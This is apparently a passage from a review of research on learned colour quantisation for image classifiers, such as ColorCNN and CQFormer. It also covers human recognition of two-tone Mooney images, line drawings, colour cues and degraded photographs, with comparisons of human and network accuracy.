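The soft image has four shades instead of two, so the classifier may succeed on it and still fail on the finished image. Hou and colleagues made training harder by adding random noise to the soft image. They also added a penalty, R, for colours that no pixel clearly takes:

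R = log2(C) × (1 − the average over all colours of the largest m(u, v, c) in the image)

R is 0.1 in the example, and would be 0 if each colour had at least one pixel assigned to it with certainty. In a test with eight colours on STL-10, AlexNet classified 69.7% of the images correctly. Without the penalty, accuracy was 67.5% and the average image used only 5.1 of its eight colours. With the penalty but without the noise, accuracy was 67.8%. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Color-Oriented Redundancy Reduction in Dataset Distillation*, had a similar problem with a network that reduces the colours of small synthetic training sets. When they trained it on the task alone, it left most of the palette unused, so they added one loss to make the network use every colour and another to make it use the colours more evenly.

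### Accuracy with two colours

The table shows AlexNet's percentage accuracy on original photographs and on ColorCNN's two-colour versions, and ColorCNN's gain over ordinary quantisation methods in percentage points.

| Dataset | Originals | ColorCNN, two colours | Gain over ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 82.1 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| STL-10 | 73.8 | 52.3 | 9.6 |
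| Tiny ImageNet | 50.2 | 26.0 | 14.5 |

AlexNet kept 95% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, so two colours can be enough to separate ten broad categories, even at 32 × 32 pixels and without retraining the classifier. It kept only 40% on CIFAR-100, which has more categories that are harder to tell apart. The drop to 71% on STL-10 is more surprising, because STL-10 also has ten categories and its images have nine times as many pixels to show shapes. However, ColorCNN had 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and only 5,000 for STL-10. Its success probably depends on how well it has learned the categories, as well as on how much information a two-colour image can hold.

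Hou and colleagues also compared ColorCNN with JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, at equal file size. They saved the quantised images as PNG files, which lose no information and store large areas of a single colour in few bytes. At file sizes below 0.2 bits per pixel, an AlexNet-style network was 13.2 percentage points more accurate on the two-colour images than on the JPEG images.

ColorCNN+, a later version, raised the lead to 19.3 points. A 96 × 96 image at that size takes up about 1,800 bits, less than a fifth of the size of its uncompressed two-colour index map. JPEG can use any number of colours, but its designers tuned it to human vision rather than to the details that a particular classifier needs.

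### Faithful colours or recognisable ones

ColorCNN does badly with larger palettes. On CIFAR-100 with 64 colours, ResNet-18 scored 51.0% on images from ColorCNN and 70.8% on those from median cut. ColorCNN draws most of an image in just a few of the 64 available colours, because it classifies each pixel separately and has no step that groups similar colours. Hou and colleagues designed ColorCNN+ to correct this. ColorCNN+ also handles any palette of up to 64 colours with one set of weights, whereas ColorCNN needs separate training for each palette size.

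ColorCNN+ learns partly by imitating median cut. The two methods number their colours differently, so comparing the index maps directly would be meaningless. Hou and colleagues instead compare pairs of pixels, and penalise ColorCNN+ when it separates a pair that median cut puts together, or joins a pair that median cut separates. In the four-pixel example, grouping pixel 3 with pixels 1 and 2 would incur a penalty. The full loss is

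L = classification loss + λ × imitation loss + γ × R

where λ and γ are fixed weights, and R now includes two further terms that encourage even use of the palette and clear choices at each pixel. A higher λ makes the colours more faithful to the photograph. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent. On the originals it was 76.4%.

| Colours | Median cut | ColorCNN | ColorCNN+, λ = 0 | ColorCNN+, λ = 3 | ColorCNN+, λ = 10 |
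|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 23.7 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 33.1 | 45.7 | 39.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 44.9 |
| 16 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| 32 | 66.2 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 51.0 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with two colours and 15.1 with four, but raised it by 9.6 points with 64. Hou and colleagues explain that a large palette preserves most of the structure anyway, so adding accurate colours helps more. Two colours are too few to preserve both structure and accurate colour, and the grouping that best matches the original colours differs from the one that works best for the classifier. They chose λ = 3 as a compromise.

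On the stylised images described earlier, the gain with two colours was much larger. ResNet-18 scored 66.4% with ColorCNN+ and 36.4% with median cut, compared with 72.0% before quantisation. On Pascal VOC, ColorCNN+ raised the share of completely correct answers from 9.6% to 13.1%.

### What the quantised images retain

Hou and colleagues inspected the two-colour images that ColorCNN+ made for single-label classifiers, which name one object per photograph. The images kept outlines such as a boat's hull, a cat's body and an aeroplane's wings. They also kept surface detail that median cut usually loses, including a tabby's stripes, a bird's beak and breast, and a car's wheels and windscreen.

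The images varied with the classifier used in training. Those made for AlexNet were mainly coarse shapes, with no detail on a bird's breast or a boat's deck, while those made for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 had more detail in both places. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to AlexNet's limited capacity, which prevents it from making full use of fine detail.

With the multi-label classifier trained on Pascal VOC, ColorCNN+ drew the outlines of people, horses, bottles, desks and motorbikes in four colours, but usually left out eyes, mouths, and background signs and trees. Hou and colleagues again suggest limited capacity as the reason, since finding several objects of different sizes is harder than finding one. But the photographs also differ. A small person in a crowded scene has fewer pixels for a mouth than a cat that fills the frame. Training both kinds of classifier on the same photographs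 would separate the effect of the task from that of the images. All these observations come from a few examples that Hou and colleagues judged by eye, without measuring how much outline or texture remained.

### Learned palettes and human colour names

In *Name Your Colour For the Task*, Su, Gu and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that must recognise objects with few colours would divide up colours as human languages do. Their quantiser, CQFormer, has one branch that assigns each pixel a colour number and another that chooses the palette. The palette branch compares each of C learned vectors with features from all parts of the image, then turns each result into the red, green and blue values of one palette colour. A palette colour therefore doesn't have to be the mean of the pixels assigned to it, although the training loss favours groups of similar colours and a close match to the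 original image.

CQFormer is trained together with its ResNet-18 classifier, which makes its results hard to compare with ColorCNN's. With two colours, accuracy was 80.7% on CIFAR-10, 50.6% on CIFAR-100 and 45.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is more than twice the best for ColorCNN+, but CQFormer's classifier was trained on two-colour images, while the classifier used with ColorCNN+ was trained only on photographs. Much of the difference may come from removing this mismatch between training and test images, known as domain shift.

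Joint training may also explain why faithful colour helped CQFormer slightly even with two colours, because a classifier that can adapt to the quantised images has less need of distorted colours. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by 1.2 points without the term that rewards similar colours within a group, and by 0.5 without the term that rewards a close match to the original. When Su and colleagues forced every image to use the same two colours, accuracy fell to 30.4%, and blue skies came out light yellow.

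Su and colleagues also tested CQFormer on object detection, in which a network must both locate and name each object. On the COCO collection, a detector's average precision was 45.0 in full colour. With two colours it was 13.9 for CQFormer and 11.5 for median cut, and with 64 colours it was 29.8 for CQFormer and 23.2 for median cut. CQFormer's detector had again trained on quantised images. For median cut, they followed Hou and colleagues' procedure, which uses a network trained on unaltered photographs, so part of CQFormer's lead may come from the difference in training.

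Su and colleagues compared CQFormer's colours with those of human language using the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named the colours of 320 chips. In 1978, speakers of one of these languages, Nafaanra, had three colour terms: one for light colours, one for dark and one for warm or reddish colours. Su and colleagues trained CQFormer to reproduce these three categories while it classified CIFAR-10, then allowed it a fourth. The new colour was a yellow-green that split off from the dark category. This agrees with a theory published in 1969 by the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay, that a language with these three terms next acquires one for yellow or green. ColorCNN, trained the same way, produced a brown as its fourth colour.

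The experiment is too narrow to give the strong support that Su and colleagues claim for the view that innate physiology constrains colour terms. It used one language and one set of photographs, and it built in the first three human categories, so only the fourth emerged from the experiment. The theory also allows the fourth to be either yellow or green, and a yellow-green could reflect the grass and foliage behind the animals in CIFAR-10. When they trained the fourth colour on classification alone, it covered only a small part of the colour chart. It spread further when they added the losses that favour similar colours within each group.

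Su and colleagues also note that accuracy rises with the number of colours along a curve much like the one linguists have calculated for efficient colour naming. This resemblance is weak evidence, because almost any quantiser gives a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. They call the work preliminary. Their network's colour categories look quite different from human ones, and the simulation leaves out culture, environment and contact between languages.

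### Structure of the object or a code for its label?

Hou and colleagues conclude that the patterns in their two-colour images are "key structures" for recognition. High accuracy does not establish this, because the quantiser receives the full-colour photograph and is trained with the correct labels. It could detect a dog in the photograph and then produce whatever pattern makes the classifier output "dog", whether or not that pattern was in the photograph. A two-colour image can easily encode the category this way. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, its index map holds 1,024 bits, and specifying one of ten categories takes fewer than four. Adversarial images show that a classifier can respond to patterns unrelated to the object.

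Replacing the labels with the classifier's own predictions does not remove the problem, because those predictions still train the quantiser towards a particular category. Hou and colleagues trained a variant of ColorCNN+ to reproduce the classifier's predictions for the original photographs, and accuracy with two colours was 18.5%, close to the usual 19.9%. The JPEG comparison has the same weakness, since a quantiser that has already recognised the object can save space by storing little more than its category.

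ColorCNN's method works against a pure code because its palette colours are averages of real pixels, so a pattern that ignores the light and dark areas of the photograph comes out faint. If the four-pixel example grouped pixel 1 with pixel 4 and pixel 2 with pixel 3, the two colours would be 115 and 105, almost the same grey. The low accuracy on CIFAR-100 also shows that ColorCNN can't encode the right answer in every image. Blurring CQFormer's two-colour images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 80.7% to 80.6%, which suggests that the useful pattern is fairly coarse, although a code could be coarse as well. A code is more plausible for CQFormer, because the classifier can learn to recognise whatever patterns the quantiser produces. Su and colleagues describe the quantiser as a speaker and the classifier as a listener.

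Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence by training new ResNet-18 networks on quantised CIFAR-10 images and testing them on ordinary photographs. With two colours, the networks trained on images from learned quantisers scored lowest, with 44.1% for ColorCNN, 48.8% for ColorCNN+ and 49.5% for CQFormer, compared with 57.9% for octree and 70.9% for median cut. This suggests that the learned quantisers did not keep the structure that matters most, because images that kept it should be good training material.

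A code would produce this result, because a network that learned to rely on it wouldn't find it in ordinary photographs. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the result to learned quantisers breaking up edges and textures, which distorts the features a new network learns. Median cut also stays closer to the original colours, so its training images differ less from the ordinary photographs used for testing. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that images one classifier recognises well may be poor examples of what the objects look like.

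Yu and colleagues got better results from a quantiser that gives each pixel the nearest colour in a palette shared by many images. They sorted the training images into 20 groups with similar colours and chose two colours for each group, giving more weight to the regions that contribute most to a classifier's answer. They then adjusted the palettes to preserve edges. New networks trained on these images classified 79.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, or 76.8% without the edge adjustment. This quantiser can't draw a separate pattern for each image, so the benefit more likely comes from structure in the photographs.

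A more direct test would be to show ColorCNN's images to classifiers that were not used to train it. Hou and colleagues always tested a quantiser with the classifier it was trained on, so their results can't show whether AlexNet's two-colour images would also work for VGG-16 or a vision transformer. Success would be evidence against a code that only one network can read, but it would not rule out misleading patterns, because these often transfer between networks trained on similar data. Another test would be to train the quantiser towards a wrong label. If it could make a classifier label most two-colour images of dogs "ship", high accuracy on the correct labels would be weak evidence that the images preserve the structure of dogs.

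Recognition by people would be stronger evidence. A study could ask viewers who had not seen the originals to name the objects in ColorCNN's images and in median-cut images with the same two colours. If they did better with ColorCNN's, the quantiser must have kept something that belongs to the object. If they did no better, the patterns could still be real details that networks use and people do not. No published study appears to have tried any of these three tests.

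## How little do people need to see to recognise an object?

People can name a common object from a line drawing shown for a tenth of a second, but the same people may look at a large, sharp two-tone photograph for much longer and see only black and white blotches. Human recognition depends on which information is missing from a picture, not just how much, and on how long the viewer has and whether they know what to look for.

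### Two-tone images and the effect of a cue

In 1957 the psychologist Craig Mooney published a study of children's closure, the ability to see a whole object in a picture that shows only fragments of it. He made his test pictures by hand, colouring regions of an image black or white. Researchers now call such pictures Mooney images and usually make them by computer. They blur a greyscale photograph slightly to remove noise and fine detail, then apply a brightness threshold.

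A Mooney image is hard to read because its edges are ambiguous. An edge between black and white may be the border of an object, the rim of a shadow or a change in surface colour, and the picture doesn't show which. For example, when a white mug on a pale table is lit from the left, the lit side of the mug and the table behind it both turn white, so the mug's left border disappears. The shaded side and the shadow on the table merge into a single black shape, so the right border disappears too.

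A two-tone picture called a Mooney image often becomes clear once the viewer has seen the original photograph. The image has not changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer now knows. Psychologists call this influence of knowledge on perception top-down processing. Mooney images are useful for studying it because an experimenter can change what people see without changing the picture.

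### Threshold, blur and choice of photograph

Some Mooney images are much harder to recognise than others. Reining and Wallis (2024), in *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation*, tested how much the difficulty depends on the threshold and blur used to make them. They never showed participants the original photographs, so their results concern recognition without a cue.

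They compared four ways of choosing the threshold. The first used the average brightness of the image. The second, Otsu's method, split the pixels into black and white groups so that brightness varied as little as possible within each group. The third chose the threshold that produced the most edge pixels, and the fourth chose the one that produced edges closest to those of the blurred photograph.

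In the first experiment, two observers, one of them an author, each viewed 2,000 two-tone images made by applying four thresholding methods to 500 photographs of objects. Each image appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the observer then chose the object's name from a list of four objects with similar shapes. Both observers were right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy ranged only from 77% to 81% across the four methods, although most pairs of methods produced images that differed in more than 15% of their pixels.

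These scores are unusually high for Mooney images, probably in part because the observers had a list of names to choose from. In a pilot study without a list, participants did very poorly. With four names to choose from, viewers know what to look for, even after the picture has gone. Many of the photographs also had plain backgrounds, and each returned four times in different versions. The observers said they sometimes remembered the answer because they had seen other pictures of the same kind of object in a separate memory task.

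For the second experiment, Reining and Wallis dropped the memory task and recruited 15 new observers. They used 40 photographs and three strengths of blur, with standard deviations of 2, 4 and 6 pixels on images 800 pixels wide. More blur lowered recognition, probably because it distorts edges that viewers would otherwise join into contours. The choice of threshold again made little difference, except that the edge-matching method did worse at the strongest blur.

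The choice of photograph mattered far more than either. Reining and Wallis measured difficulty in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of a correct answer. The standard deviation was 2.25 between photographs and 0.52 between observers. If an average observer recognised a typical photograph half the time, they would recognise a photograph one standard deviation easier about 90% of the time. An observer one standard deviation better than average would recognise the typical photograph only about 63% of the time. The selection exaggerates this contrast, because Reining and Wallis deliberately took roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and difficult photographs from the first experiment. They suspect that clutter and noise make a photograph harder to recognise in two tones, but did not test this.

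### Recognition before and after the cue

Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *MooneyMaker*, measured the effect of the cue directly. They also tested whether displaced edges make a Mooney image hard to read, using this measure of the difference between two sets of edges:

L(E_T, E_M) = (d(E_T, E_M) + d(E_M, E_T)) / 2

E_T is the set of edge pixels in the photograph, and E_M is the set in the two-tone image. d(A, B) is the average distance from each pixel in A to the nearest pixel in B. Suppose the photograph has one vertical edge, and the two-tone image has the same edge plus a false edge of the same length, 20 pixels to its right. Every edge pixel in the photograph has an exact match in the two-tone image, so d(E_T, E_M) is 0. Half the edge pixels in the two-tone image are 20 pixels from the nearest edge pixel in the photograph, and the rest match exactly, so d(E_M, E_T) is 10 and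 L is 5.

Two of their methods chose the blur and threshold that made L as small as possible, which kept the edges close to those of the photograph. Two others made L as large as possible, with a penalty for images that were mostly black or mostly white, because nobody could recognise anything in a blank picture even with a cue. Within each pair, one method found edges with the Canny detector and the other with a neural network that marks mainly the contours of objects. The fifth method used a fixed blur and took the average brightness as the threshold.

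Thirty students viewed two-tone versions of 54 photographs, 18 each of objects, scenes and faces. The program picked one of the five methods at random for each photograph and student. The students saw each image for 1.5 seconds, then typed one or two words to describe it. Next, they watched each two-tone image and its photograph fade into each other twice. They then repeated the first task with the same two-tone images in a new order.

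A language model scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the correct label, with 1 for an exact match. One student described a waterfall as "plants" before the cue, which scored 0.35, and as "river" afterwards, which scored 0.57. Because close answers receive partial credit, the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

The cue raised scores for all five methods. It helped most with the images whose edges had moved furthest from those of the photograph, which were also the hardest at first. But these images were still harder after the cue than the other methods' images had been before it, so knowing the photograph makes up for only part of the damage to the edges.

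Matching the photograph's edges as closely as possible gave no significant advantage over using the fixed blur and average threshold. Reining and colleagues suggest that reducing a photograph to two tones may lose too much information for a better threshold to help, or that many of the edges they kept were clutter.

The experiment had no group that saw the two-tone images twice without the photographs, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Memory may explain more, because a student could recognise a pattern of blotches, remember which photograph went with it and type the answer without seeing the object in the pattern. People can remember such patterns, at least briefly. In the memory task of the 2024 study, the two observers picked the image they had just seen from three images of the same kind of object 93% and 97% of the time.

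The students also rated the images as easier to interpret after the cue, though remembering the answer could also have raised their ratings. Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher provided stronger evidence that knowledge changes perception itself. They reported in 2018 that knowing what the object is sharpens the early stages of vision that detect simple features such as edges.

### Line drawings and the parts of objects

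A line drawing also leaves out most colour, shading and texture, but the artist can keep the borders of an object's parts and omit the shadows. Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise objects mainly from these parts. In his theory, recognition-by-components, the visual system divides an object at its concavities, the inward bends where one part meets another. It then matches each part to one of 36 simple volumes, such as cylinders, cones and bricks, which he called geons. The geons and their arrangement identify the object. For example, a cup and a pail both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the handle joins the cup at the side and the pail at the top.

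People can tell geons apart by properties that look the same from almost any angle, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. Biederman estimated that two geons can be joined in 57.6 ways on average. With 36 geons, this gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 75,000, possible objects made of two geons, and about 154 million made of three. He also estimated that people know some 30,000 objects by sight, so two or three geons should usually be enough to identify an object.

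He and his colleagues tested this with drawings of 36 objects, which 48 participants saw for 100 milliseconds each. A jumble of lines immediately followed each drawing to stop participants from processing it further. Some versions showed only a few parts, such as an aeroplane reduced from nine parts to its fuselage and two wings. When participants saw three or four parts of an object that needed six or nine to look complete, they named it correctly almost 90% of the time. The artists usually kept the largest parts, so three randomly chosen parts might not work as well.

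Biederman and Ginny Ju then compared simple line drawings with colour photographs of the same objects, in a study published in full in 1988. Participants saw each picture for 50 to 100 milliseconds. On average, they responded 11 milliseconds faster to the photographs, but their error rate on the photographs was 3.9% higher. Colour, texture and shading therefore gave no clear overall advantage for common objects with distinct edges. Biederman expected people to recognise photographs better than drawings where edges are hard to find. The style of the drawing can also matter. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that people took longer to name drawings with narrow lines.

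### Which missing lines destroy recognition

If people rely on parts to recognise an object, deleting lines should do the most harm where it hides the divisions between parts. Biederman made two damaged versions of each of 35 drawings, with about the same amount of line missing from both. In the "recoverable" version, the gaps were in the middle of lines, where a viewer can fill them by continuing a straight line or a smooth curve. In the "nonrecoverable" version, the gaps were at the concavities, and the remaining pieces lined up across them. A cup's handle, for instance, seemed to run smoothly into the back rim, so the two parts looked like one. He also altered corners and introduced misleading symmetry.

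The nonrecoverable drawings were almost impossible to name. The median error rate was 100%, and participants who had not seen the intact drawings got more than 75% wrong even with five seconds to look. When participants did name a drawing correctly, it was usually because some part of the object had survived, such as the rings of a pair of scissors.

Participants got 65% of the recoverable drawings wrong when shown them for 100 milliseconds, although they could name intact drawings almost perfectly in that time. With longer exposures, they named most of the recoverable drawings correctly. Biederman concluded that people need about 200 milliseconds to fill in the gaps, and that they must be looking at the image rather than remembering it.

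Another experiment tested whether the nonrecoverable drawings were hard only because their corners were missing. Biederman and a colleague removed 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines from 18 drawings, either at the corners or between them, without creating false connections. When 65% was removed and participants saw each drawing for 100 milliseconds, they got 54% wrong if the corners were missing and 31% wrong if the gaps were elsewhere. When they saw each drawing for 750 milliseconds, they got less than 10% wrong in both cases. Missing corners slow people down, but false connections between parts can make an object unrecognisable however long people look.

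Reducing a photograph to two tones can cause the same kind of damage. In the earlier example, the border between the mug and its shadow vanishes, and their outlines join into one shape that matches no part of the mug. This may be why some Mooney images stay unreadable even though their edges are sharp.

Prior knowledge helped Biederman's participants much less than the Mooney experiments would suggest. Reading the objects' names beforehand made no difference. Participants who had seen each intact drawing for three seconds did somewhat better, but still failed on more than 60% of the nonrecoverable drawings. One likely reason is that they had to match the damaged drawing to a picture in memory, whereas Reining and colleagues faded each photograph into its two-tone version, which shows the viewer exactly which blotch belongs to which part. The names in the 2024 study also narrowed the choice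 to four, while Biederman's list covered the whole set of objects.

In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) adapted Biederman's test for networks. They trained four networks to recognise regular polygons, and all four exceeded 99.7% accuracy. They then erased between 10% and 70% of each outline, either at the corners or in the middle of the sides. Three of the networks did worse when the middles were missing, whereas Biederman found that people did worse when the corners were missing. The fourth, a vision transformer, did about equally well on both. Tang and Ley did not test people on the polygons, however. Corners may matter less for polygons than for cups, because a polygon has no separate parts to confuse and a viewer can find its missing corners by extending the sides.

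### When colour helps

Biederman and Ju expected that if people use colour to recognise objects, it would help most with objects that have a characteristic colour, such as bananas. They found no such advantage. In *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, Tanaka and Presnell (1999) attributed this result to the choice of objects. They considered a colour diagnostic of an object if people strongly associate it with that object and it helps distinguish the object from similar ones. Brown is typical of chairs but also of tables, so it does little to identify a chair.

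To measure how diagnostic an object's colour is, Tanaka and Presnell gave 30 students ten seconds to list three visual features for each of 48 objects, and then asked for its typical colour. At least 80% of the students listed colour first for lemons, carrots and fire engines, but almost none did for dogs or hammers. The test included seven objects that Biederman and Ju had classed as having diagnostic colours. Only the banana scored high, while fish, nails and forks were among those that scored low.

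In one of their experiments, 30 other students read a name and then pressed a key to show whether the picture that followed matched it. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for matching pictures.

| Link between object and colour | Usual colour | Greyscale | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, such as a carrot | 612 | 667 | 718 |
| Weak, such as a saw | 630 | 635 | 662 |

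The differences in the second row were not statistically significant. People took about equally long to recognise the two groups of objects in greyscale, so differences in how distinctive their shapes are do not easily explain the result. Networks showed the same order in the tests by Singh and colleagues, but the people in this experiment mainly slowed down. Across both groups, they made errors on 2% of pictures in the usual colours, 3% in greyscale and 5% in the wrong colours.

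The human finding only roughly fits Singh and colleagues' description of it as a difference between natural objects such as fruit and man-made ones such as aeroplanes. Tanaka and Presnell tested no aeroplanes. Their objects with diagnostic colours included taxis, bricks and stop signs, while dogs, birds and fish were in the other group. Still, eight of the original twelve objects with diagnostic colours were fruit or vegetables, which tend to have fixed colours and fairly similar shapes. Colour consistently sped up recognition across the tasks only for carrots, corn and lemons.

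*The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, found that colour improved performance by 0.43 standard deviations for objects with diagnostic colours. For other objects, the improvement was 0.18 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

Evidence is mixed on whether colour helps more when shape is hard to see. When Tanaka and Presnell blurred their colour pictures, the average response time rose from 753 to 932 milliseconds. The increase was larger for objects without a diagnostic colour, but the difference was not significant when they analysed the results by object instead of by participant, so it may not hold for other objects. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision*, found that colour helped people with normal sight name foods faster, but that blurring the pictures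 did not significantly increase this benefit.

### The smallest recognisable pictures

Lowering a photograph's resolution removes fine detail but keeps its colours and general layout. Antonio Torralba showed in 2009 that people can identify the type of scene in a colour picture of only 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. They could also name four or five of the objects in it with about 80% accuracy, including some they could not recognise in isolation. The rest of the scene helps viewers guess what a vague patch is. For example, a pale blob above a bathroom sink is probably a mirror.

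At 24 bits per pixel, such a picture has a raw size of 24,576 bits. The two-tone images that Reining and colleagues showed their students had a raw size of a million bits, one per pixel. That is about 40 times as much, yet many of them were hard to read. For people, a scene's layout and shading can matter more than the number of pixels or the sharpness of edges.

Individual objects have a lower limit too, and recognition can fail abruptly when a picture reaches it. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of the participants could no longer identify the object. A picture just above this limit is a minimal recognisable image. Most people can identify it, but most no longer can if it is cropped slightly more or its resolution is lowered slightly further.

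Ullman and colleagues measured the drop by subtracting the share of people who recognised the reduced picture from the share who recognised the minimal one. If 90% recognise the minimal picture and 20% the reduced one, this "recognition gap" is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71, so a small loss of detail made the picture unrecognisable to most people. The method guarantees some gap, because it selects pictures on either side of the 50% mark, but a gradual decline would have produced a much smaller one.

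Computer vision models had an average gap of only 0.14 on the same pairs of pictures. A model that fails on both pictures in a pair has a gap of zero, so the small average does not mean that the models were more robust than people. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models of the time lacked.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) disputes the comparison because the pictures were chosen using people's answers. The pairs were at the limit of human recognition, and a network may reach its own limit at a different crop or resolution. When the search for minimal images used a network's answers instead, the network's recognition also dropped sharply. Such a sharp drop is therefore not unique to people, although people and networks may still need different details to recognise a picture.

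## Do people or networks do better on the same degraded photographs?

In early tests, people recognised degraded photographs better than networks did for almost every kind of degradation except changes of colour. Networks trained on far more pictures have since caught up on most of these tests, at least when people see each picture for only a fifth of a second. But the networks still tend to get different pictures wrong than people do. None of these studies reduced the size of the palette, so the nearest evidence on colour quantisation comes from tests of greyscale, colour overlays, low contrast, blur and noise.

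### Blur and noise without a time limit

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested people and networks on photographs of ten breeds of dog. They recruited 15 people online and dropped one who got only 8% of the undegraded photographs right. Average accuracy on those photographs was 92.9%. Participants first studied 25 pictures of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They had no time limit and typically spent about six seconds on an undegraded photograph.

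The three networks, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, had already been trained on ImageNet. Dodge and Karam gave each a new final layer for the ten breeds and trained it on the same pictures people had studied. They also fine-tuned a second version of each network, training it further on blurred or noisy pictures.

People and networks did about equally well on undegraded photographs, but people did much better on blurred and noisy ones. Fine-tuning the networks narrowed this gap but did not close it. People lost accuracy faster with blur than with noise, while networks did the opposite.

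The scoring probably helped people a little. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest degradation. A correct answer also counted for all the milder strengths, while after a wrong answer the photograph appeared again later in a clearer version. Someone guessing at random each time would be right on at least one of the first three attempts for 27% of the photographs. A network that gives the same breed every time is right for only 10%, however many attempts it gets. Without fine-tuning, the networks did put most of the heavily degraded photographs into one or two breeds.

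### A fifth of a second per picture

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, gave people much less time. Participants looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the photograph for 200 milliseconds and a pattern of noise for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories. The noise pattern limits feedback in the brain, the signals that later stages of vision send back to earlier ones. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 process an image in a single forward pass without feedback, so limiting it in people made the comparison more even.

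The networks did better than people on undegraded colour photographs, but people did better with a moderate amount of noise. People's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. People also did far better with eidolons, pictures distorted to imitate how objects look at the edge of vision. At one intermediate level of distortion, people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%. At low contrast, people outperformed AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16, which still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, where people could only guess.

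As the noise increased, the networks gave most of their answers from only a few categories. At a noise level where people still got nearly half the pictures right, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all the pictures and VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People continued to use all 16 categories about equally. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network may treat it as part of the object's texture. That would explain why a network settles on one category, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

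A larger study followed a year later. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on twelve degradations, over 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with every colour replaced by its opposite. People were slightly ahead on three kinds:

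- low contrast
- phase noise, which treats the image as a sum of waves and shifts them at random
- power equalisation, which gives every image the same balance of coarse and fine detail

They had a larger lead on the other seven: noise, blur, rotation, three kinds of eidolon, and high-pass filtering, which removes broad areas of light and dark and keeps the fine detail.

### Greyscale and coloured overlays

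In the 2017 study, converting photographs to greyscale lowered people's accuracy by 1.9 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The three networks lost 4.8 points on average, and AlexNet lost more than 7. These losses are much smaller than the 24 points AlexNet lost in De and Pedersen's test on ImageNet. One likely reason is that colour is less useful for telling a chair from a truck than for distinguishing 1,000 categories that include many similar animals. De and Pedersen's greyscale conversion also removed more structure.

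A strong colour cast is a harder test. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, Van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught people and networks to distinguish seven kinds of primate, including gorillas, baboons and ring-tailed lemurs. Both learned from the same 15 photographs per category, but the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Each test picture either had a red, green or blue overlay or was twisted into a whirl at one of three strengths. The online study recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 63, who answered at their own pace. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the median for people.

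| Pictures | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Colour overlay | 81.0 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Mild whirl | 81.0 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Medium whirl | 76.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| Strong whirl | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

Each condition had only 21 pictures. With the overlay, the median number correct fell from 18 (85.7%) to 17 (81.0%) for people and from 16 (76.2%) to 8 (38.1%) for the networks. ResNet-50 got 5 right, and guessing would give 3.

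All three networks did worse, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the test could not have reached significance with so few networks. The range from 24% to 52% also shows how much the median depends on which networks the researchers choose. The direction of the drop agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that wrong colours usually harm networks more than missing colours do. Van Dyck and Gruber also tested the networks without the extra training, so that they could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Without it, they often labelled green pictures "cucumber" and whirled ones "snail" or "coil".

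### Training on degraded photographs

The networks in the 2018 comparison had learned from ordinary photographs, so they may have failed because they could not use what was left in a degraded picture, or just because they had never been trained on one like it. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks, almost identical to ResNet-50, from scratch on the 16 categories. They trained one network on each kind of image, with the strength of the degradation varying from picture to picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an intermediate strength.

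| Test pictures | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on the same kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Greyscale | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 |
| Contrast lowered to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
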